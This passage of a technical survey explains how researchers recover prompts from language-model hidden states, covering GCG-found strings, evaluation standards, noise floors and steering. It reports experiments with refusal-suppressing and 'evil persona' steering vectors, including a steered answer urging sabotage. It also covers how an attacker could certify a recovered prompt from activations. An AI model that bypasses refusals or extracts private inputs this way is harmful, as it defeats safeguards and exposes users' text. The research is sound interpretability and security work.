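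If a search fails at the first position but the nearest tokens form a sensible prompt, the target has probably been altered. Steering, added noise, or a slightly different model could each cause this. The searcher may have already found the right string and be rejecting it.

### Matching less than a hidden state

The best-known examples of unreadable strings come from searches that compared only outputs. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) generated 100 responses to a prompt, then used GCG to find another string that made those responses as likely as possible. They measured the difference between the two prompts with the KL divergence, the average logarithm of how many times more likely a response is under the original prompt than under the new one. It is zero if both prompts give identical probabilities.

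| True prompt | Paraphrase written by GPT-4 | KL | String found by GCG | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | begins "Produ" and ends "cation of stars efect" | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno" | 3.7 |

The unreadable strings came much closer than the paraphrases, but they were still not close. A divergence of 4.4 means that the true prompt makes a typical response about 80 times more likely than the unreadable string does. The paraphrases were also a weak comparison, since a question about your garden calls for a different answer from a request for two methods.

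The returned strings keep important words such as "aerate soil". In the most successful version of the search, GCG started from GPT-4's paraphrase, so some of these words may come from the paraphrase. A search that started from arbitrary tokens did only about as well as the paraphrases. Adding a penalty for unnatural text made the match worse on 70% of the prompts.

Many of the strings also worked on other models. GPT-4 judged that Google's Gemini Pro answered 75 of 100 faithfully. Different models have different hidden states, so the strings more likely worked because of their surviving keywords than because of a coincidence in the original model's activations.

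Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, looked at what each token in such a string contributes. They used a version of GCG to find 208 strings of ten tokens that made Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a longer natural prompt. Again, the search matched only outputs. They then deleted and replaced tokens one at a time:

- About 20% of the tokens could go without changing the continuation. They were probably there because the search had to fill ten places.
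- The last token was almost never removable, and it usually formed a natural link to the continuation.
- A typical remaining token had 15 substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, but the average was 303, because some tokens were mere filler with hundreds of unrelated substitutes.
- Tokens with few substitutes acted as keywords. "Tehran" could become "Iran", for example.

With about eight tokens left and 303 substitutes for each, a single string has roughly 2,400 neighbours that produce the same continuation. If the injectivity theorem applies, all of them have different last-token states, and an output-only search does not favour the one with the right state. Rakotonirina and colleagues also cite earlier work in which unreadable prompts and comparable natural text often took distinct paths through a model's layers, which is direct evidence that such strings need not be near-collisions.

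A single number is even easier to match. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) describes a search for text that strongly activates one neuron in Pythia-12B, which also gives some weight to fluency. One neuron responded to "for example", to the Spanish word "ejemplo" and to misspellings such as "Exsample". These inputs all produce a high value for that neuron, but the rest of the hidden state can differ.

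### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy's loss stays high | gradients too large or too small, or too few steps | inspect the gradients, cap their length, restart, allow more steps |
| The proxy matches, but the returned token's state is far from the target | the nearest embedding belongs to the wrong token | run more candidates through the model, including likely next tokens |
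| Proxies are longer than any real embedding | nothing keeps them near the vocabulary | penalise the distance to the nearest embedding |
| One position fails and most later ones follow | a wrong token in the prefix | go back to the first failure and test the whole vocabulary there |
| Different starts give different unreadable strings, all far from the target | token swaps have become stuck | change several tokens at once, restart, or obtain a target state for every position |
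| The search keeps returning to the same strings | GCG is looping | keep a list of visited strings and exclude them |
| The output matches, but the hidden state does not | the loss measured only outputs | put the hidden state in the loss |
| Nothing matches at the first position, but the nearest tokens form a sensible prompt | steering, added noise or a different model | check how the target was produced and measure the noise again |
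| A wrong string's state is within the noise floor of the target | a true near-collision | use more target states or more precise ones |

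## Deciding whether the recovery succeeded

Researchers judge recovered prompts by at least six standards, each of which supports a different claim. The same string can pass one standard and fail another.

| Standard | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | this was the prompt | nothing about the wording |
| Token accuracy | this share of the positions is right | whether the wrong ones matter |
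| Character similarity | the two texts look alike | whether they mean the same |
| Same meaning | the prompt was about this | the exact wording, and anything the judge missed |
| Same activations within noise | this string would produce the target | whether another string would too |
| Same behaviour | the model responds to this string in a similar way | what the original prompt was |

Exact match, token accuracy, and similarity in characters or meaning all require the true prompt, so they apply only in tests where it is known. Someone trying to recover an unknown prompt has to judge success from the activations or the model's responses.

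### Comparing the text

Słowikowski and Majewski report three of these measures. Exact match requires the right token at every position, and token accuracy is the share of positions with the right token. They compute character similarity with Python's SequenceMatcher, which finds the longest stretch that two texts share, then repeats this on the text to either side. The score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both texts.

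"The dose is safe" and "The dose is unsafe" have opposite meanings, but their character similarity is 0.94. The first has 16 characters, all of which match characters in the second, which has 18, so the similarity is 32/34. The next table adds three other pairs and assumes that each word is one token.

| True prompt | Recovered text | Token accuracy | Character similarity | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
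| The dose is safe | The dose is unsafe | 75% | 0.94 | no |
| The dose is safe, then a newline | The dose is safe | 80% | 0.97 | yes |
| The dose is safe | That amount is harmless | 25% | 0.46 | yes |
| The dog bit the man | The man bit the dog | 60% | 0.68 | no |

All four recoveries fail exact match, including the one that lost only a newline. Token accuracy can also fall to zero if one extra token at the start shifts all the others. The token overlap that Dong and colleagues report avoids this by ignoring order, but it would give "The man bit the dog" a perfect score as a recovery of "The dog bit the man".

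Exact match can refer to the tokens or to the text. A search might return " cat" as two tokens, " c" and "at", instead of one. Someone who wants to read the prompt still gets the right text, but the token string and its hidden states are different.

Average character similarity is hard to interpret because it combines exact recoveries with failed ones. In the run where Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, the mean similarity was 0.918. Exact recoveries score 1, so the failed ones must have averaged about 0.75. Słowikowski and Majewski argue that even a similarity of 0.9 over ten tokens exposes nearly all of the text. That is fair if the harm lies in revealing the topic, since "The dose is unsafe" still shows that someone wrote about a dose, but it is wrong if anyone will act on what the text says.

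### Comparing the meaning

Judging whether the reconstructed text keeps the source's meaning usually requires a second language model. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, a model reads only the reconstructed text and answers one question about its gist and one about a detail. A judge then scores the answers against the source. A third score measures the overlap in proper nouns and numbers.

The paper's example is a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, held on March 9, 2002 and hosted by Carl Reiner. A fluent reconstruction with the wrong date and host would pass a question about the gist and fail one about the host. The overlap score would detect both errors, but it can't detect "safe" being replaced with "unsafe", because neither word is a name or number.

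These scores can also rise without the recovery improving. The paper's inverter is trained to produce text that scores well. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, four rounds of this training raised the gist score from 0.42 to 0.59 and the detail score from 0.50 to 0.62, but the share of highly repetitive outputs also rose, from 0.6% to 28%. Qwen3-32B supplied the scores for both the training and the final test, so the inverter may partly have learned to produce what this judge scores highly. Some of the gain is probably real, because the inverter also did better on new kinds of text with a different judge, and it invented patient names far less often than competing methods.

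A low score doesn't show that the state lacks the information. As the paper acknowledges, the inverter may simply have failed to extract it.

### Comparing the behaviour

Some researchers count a recovery as successful if the model responds to the recovered prompt as it did to the original. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) count every prompt whose response is close enough to the given one as a solution, for a chosen measure and tolerance. They train a second model on reversed text generated by the first, so that it can write a prompt backwards from a response. The second model can produce several prompts for one response, which they consider an advantage because a developer may want to block every prompt that leads to an unwanted answer.

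Of two candidates, the one that better matches the original prompt's behaviour may be the worse match for its meaning. In tests by Melamed and colleagues, unreadable strings often matched a prompt's behaviour more closely than GPT-4's readable paraphrases did. Such comparisons sum the KL divergence over all the tokens in a response, so the totals mean little without the response lengths.

Matching behaviour doesn't imply matching activations either. Mishra and colleagues put a steered model's answer into a prompt and told the unsteered model to copy it. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct copied it word for word, but its hidden states at those positions didn't match the steered ones.

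### Running the recovered tokens again

A searcher who doesn't know the true prompt can test a recovered string by running it through the model:

1. Use the token numbers that the search returned, not the text.
2. Run the whole string once. Because attention is causal, a single pass gives the state at every position.
3. At each position, compute the mean squared error between this state and the target. This is the discrete loss.
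4. Add up the losses from left to right and look for a jump.

Słowikowski and Majewski plotted this running total for about 2,000 prompts in GPT-2 small, and it differed by about ten orders of magnitude between correct and incorrect recoveries.

The invented example below shows the pattern. The true prompt is "The dose is safe for adults" and the search has returned "unsafe".

| Position | Recovered token | Discrete loss | Running total |
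|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 10^−12 | 10^−12 |
| 2 | dose | 10^−12 | 2 × 10^−12 |
| 3 | is | 10^−12 | 3 × 10^−12 |
| 4 | unsafe | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5 | for | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 6 | adults | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The check easily finds the error, which barely changes character similarity. The last two tokens are correct, but they follow a wrong prefix, so they also fail to reproduce their targets. The jump therefore shows where the first error is but not how many errors there are. To find any others, the searcher has to correct that token and run the string again.

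The gap is so large because the correct token leaves only rounding error, while a wrong token produces a state far from the target. The average local margin measured in GPT-2 small's last layer is 4.6, and a wrong token at that distance has a loss of 4.6²/768, or about 0.03.

A low loss at every position is strong evidence of an exact match. At the first position, only the true token or a near-collision can closely match the target state. If the first token is right, the same holds for the second, and so on. Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that an attacker or auditor can certify a recovery without seeing the original text. Their results support this under the conditions they tested: full precision, the same model for target and candidates, and a target state at every position.

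### When the check is weaker

Noise in the target narrows the gap between the losses of correct and wrong tokens. If noise moves every GPT-2 small state by a distance of 1, a correct token has a loss of about 0.0013, and a wrong token whose state is 4.6 away has a loss of about 0.03. The ratio between the losses falls from billions to about 20, which is still enough to tell the tokens apart, but only for someone who has measured the noise floor.

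The running total also becomes misleading for long prompts. With the same noise, the losses from 1,000 correct tokens add up to 1.3, and a wrong token at the end would add only 0.03. Comparing the largest single loss with the noise floor works better.

Targets from another machine, or from batches of a different size, have the same problem. Mishra and colleagues ran their candidates in batches, so even the correct token didn't match exactly. They counted a match when the nearest token was about ten times closer than the second nearest. Running inputs one at a time made the correct token's distance exactly zero, but was too slow for an exhaustive search.

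If the searcher's weights differ slightly from the original model's, the loss is higher than expected at every position, with no sudden jump. A wrong first token can produce a similar pattern, so the searcher should test the whole vocabulary at the first position before concluding that the weights differ.

A single target vector gives only one loss, which can't show where an error is. More importantly, the searcher can no longer rule out wrong tokens one position at a time and has to consider near-collisions among all possible strings. A low loss in this case shows that the string produces the target, but not that it was the prompt. A loss well above the noise floor still rules the string out if nobody has altered the target.

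SIPIT accepts tokens because they reproduce the target, so repeating the same measurement afterwards mainly catches software errors. If the searcher has states from a second layer that the search did not use, comparing those is a better test.

### When no prompt produces the target

All of this assumes that some prompt produced the target. Steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states, breaks this assumption because almost surely no prompt produces the steered state exactly. The map from prompts to states is therefore not surjective.

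A model accepts finitely many prompts, so prompts can produce only finitely many states. Suppose these states are at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and steering adds v to the state at 0. The steered state matches one that a prompt produces only if v is exactly 0, 1 or 3. If v is drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability of a match is zero.

Real steering vectors are not random. A common method is to average the states of prompts that show some trait and subtract the average for prompts that don't. Such a vector depends on the model's weights, so Mishra and colleagues apply the argument from the injectivity proof. For a given pair of prompts, one steered and one not, the weights at which their states coincide form a set of measure zero. Someone could still force a match by setting the vector to the exact difference between two prompts' states, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the states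 at the next position would then almost surely differ.

The proof has some of the same gaps as the injectivity proof. It assumes that the model has a learned vector for each position, which the Llama and Qwen models in the experiments don't have. It also assumes that no position holds the same token in all the prompts that go into an average. Chat templates break this assumption by putting the same tokens at the start of every prompt, though this probably doesn't affect the conclusion. The theorem doesn't cover quantised models, but a 4-bit version of the Llama model gave similar experimental results.

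A bigger limitation is that the theorem covers only exact matches. With probability one, a natural state with a little continuous noise added also has no prompt that produces it exactly, yet the original prompt is usually easy to recover. A searcher needs to know how far a steered state is from the nearest natural one, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

Their experiments give a partial answer. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, with two steering vectors and ten prompts for each. One vector suppressed refusals and the other gave the model an "evil" persona. The nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, even though they were too far from the steered targets for SIPIT to find a match.

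For example, one prompt asked for advice on getting ahead quickly in a career. The steered model told the user not to waste time on mediocre people and not to hesitate to sabotage others. The nearest tokens spelled out the original question exactly, and the unsteered model, given those tokens, produced ordinary advice about goals, skills and networking.

This recovery is perfect by exact match but fails by activations and behaviour, because the string doesn't account for the part of the target that steering added. Every target has a nearest string, even if that string doesn't explain it, so the result has to include its distance from the target.

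The search compared steered states only with natural states at the same position, so a longer prompt might produce a closer match. The paper also says in one place that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour. This is a stronger claim than the theorem, and Akar's suffixes made an unsteered model answer in German almost as often as steering did.

A searcher can sometimes detect and undo steering. If someone added a fixed vector at every position of the layer the target comes from, each of the target's states differs from the true prompt's by that vector. The searcher can subtract the nearest string's states from the target and compare the differences across positions. If the differences are nearly identical, subtracting their average from the target should lower the discrete loss to the noise floor.

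### The set of near-matching inputs

Interpretability researchers often take a different view of success. For Huang and colleagues, the useful result is the whole set of inputs that nearly match, because the set shows which differences the state registers and which it doesn't. For a target z, they define this set as

{x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

where f(x) is the activation for input x, D is a distance measure and ε is the threshold.

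One example is a small transformer that counts letters. It reads strings such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" and predicts how many times the letter after the bar occurs before it, here eight. In the first layer, the state at that letter encodes both the letter and its count. In the second layer, the model copies the count to the colon. Inputs that produce nearly the same activation at the colon still have the right count, but many have a different letter. This shows that the model has mostly discarded the letter once it has the count.

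*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes an older version of this idea from research on vision and hearing, in which Feather and colleagues (2023) generated images and sounds that matched a natural example's activations at a chosen layer. People could still make some sense of the images that matched early layers, but those that matched deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance at naming the object. The models had therefore learned to ignore differences that matter to people. The comparison with language models is imperfect because an optimiser can adjust a pixel, unlike a token, by any small amount, so the closest counterpart in text is a proxy vector rather than a string.

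The conclusions depend on the threshold. Huang and colleagues also studied a small model that adds three-digit numbers, and looked at the output of one attention head for 550 + 737. The table is based on the inputs they sampled, and distances are relative to the length of the target.

| Threshold | What the matching sums have in common |
|---|---|
| below 0.009 | the first number starts with 5 and the second with 7 |
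| 0.009 to 0.073 | one number starts with 5 and the other with 7, in either order |
| 0.15 to 0.38 | one of the numbers starts with 5 |

Huang and colleagues say that such conclusions differ only in detail and don't contradict each other. This must be true because raising the threshold only adds inputs to the set, but it doesn't settle whether the head keeps track of the order of the two numbers. Huang and colleagues also choose thresholds at which the sets show a coherent concept, which could lead researchers to find the concept they were looking for. To guard against this, the team replaces activations inside the model and checks that its output changes as their interpretation predicts.

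Looking only at the closest matches can be misleading too. At the plus sign in 982 + 347, the closest inputs all began with 98, suggesting that the state encoded the first two digits, but no two inputs in the task were more than 0.0184 apart at that point. Replacing the state with its average had almost no effect on the model's answers, so the model wasn't using the digit information in that state. Someone trying to recover the number could still use it if the noise were small enough.

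The set is also informative only if the sample represents it fairly. If a decoder never proposes sentences about Mary, a researcher may wrongly conclude that a state encodes John. Huang and colleagues checked every possible input for the addition task and found no close match that the decoder had neglected. Ordinary text has too many possible inputs for this check. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found evidence of the problem in a much larger model, with 27 billion parameters. They asked a language model to describe its features from example texts. Descriptions based on generated examples covered only 38% of the held-out passages that activated a feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus passages. They suspect that the generated texts were too similar, though choosing more varied ones did not close the gap.

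Whether two inputs match can also depend on which part of the vector the researcher compares. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, rotate the activation space and divide it into parts so that each state has close neighbours within each part. They examine the near-matching inputs for each part separately. In GPT-2 small, information from known circuits was much more concentrated in single parts than with a random division (0.71 against 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1). Two prompts can therefore match in the part that encodes the previous token but differ everywhere else, and a search that measures distance over the whole vector would miss that match.

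If several strings match within the noise floor, a searcher who reports only one of them overstates the result. What the matching strings share is better supported than any single string, as long as the search covered the alternatives. For example, if "born in 1847" and "born in 1851" both match, the searcher can report a birth year in the mid-1800s but not the exact year.

### A reporting checklist

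A report on a recovery should include:

1. The model, the layer, the number format, and how many target states there were and at which positions.
2. Whether anyone could have steered, rounded or added noise to the target.
3. The token numbers that the search returned, as well as the text.
4. The distance from the target at each position after running those tokens, with the distance measure. The proxy vector's loss is not a substitute.
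5. The noise floor, how the searcher measured it, and the threshold, which the searcher should fix before looking at the results.
6. The distance of the nearest alternative at each position, and any other strings that passed.
7. If the true prompt is known, exact match for tokens and for text, and a list of the errors. An average similarity doesn't show whether an error changed a name, a number or a negation.
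8. If the claim is about meaning or behaviour, who or what judged it, and whether the search was optimised for the same judge.
9. The number of prompts tried, their lengths, and all the failures.

A method that recovers every prompt in a test may still fail on others, and testing fewer prompts leaves room for a higher failure rate. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 of their GPT-2 prompts, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). For the 50 prompts they recovered from quantised models, the upper limit is about 6%.

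### A worked verdict

Suppose someone obtains the last-layer states at all eight positions of a prompt that another machine ran through GPT-2 small. In a test on 3,000 known strings, the change of machine never moved a state by more than 0.5, so the searcher sets the threshold there. The search returns "The dose is safe for adults under 60". Running these tokens and then the rest of the vocabulary at each position gives these distances:

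| Returned token | Distance from the target | Nearest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| each of the first seven | 0.2 to 0.4 | at least 3.1 |
| " 60" | 2.9 | " 65", at 0.3 |

The returned string fails because its last token is almost six times as far from the target as the noise floor allows, and another token fits. If the true prompt ends in "65", the returned string gives the wrong age limit despite a token accuracy of 88% and a character similarity of 0.97.

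The searcher replaces " 60" with " 65", which brings all eight positions within the noise floor. The searcher could then report: "We recovered 'The dose is safe for adults under 65' from eight last-layer states. The largest distance was 0.4, the noise floor was 0.5, and no other token came closer than 2.6 at any position. This was very probably the exact prompt, if the other machine used the same weights."

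If the searcher had only the last of the eight states, the same string would still match it at a distance of 0.3, but the searcher could not test the earlier tokens separately. A differently worded prompt might match just as well, so the searcher could conclude only that this string reproduces the target to within the noise.
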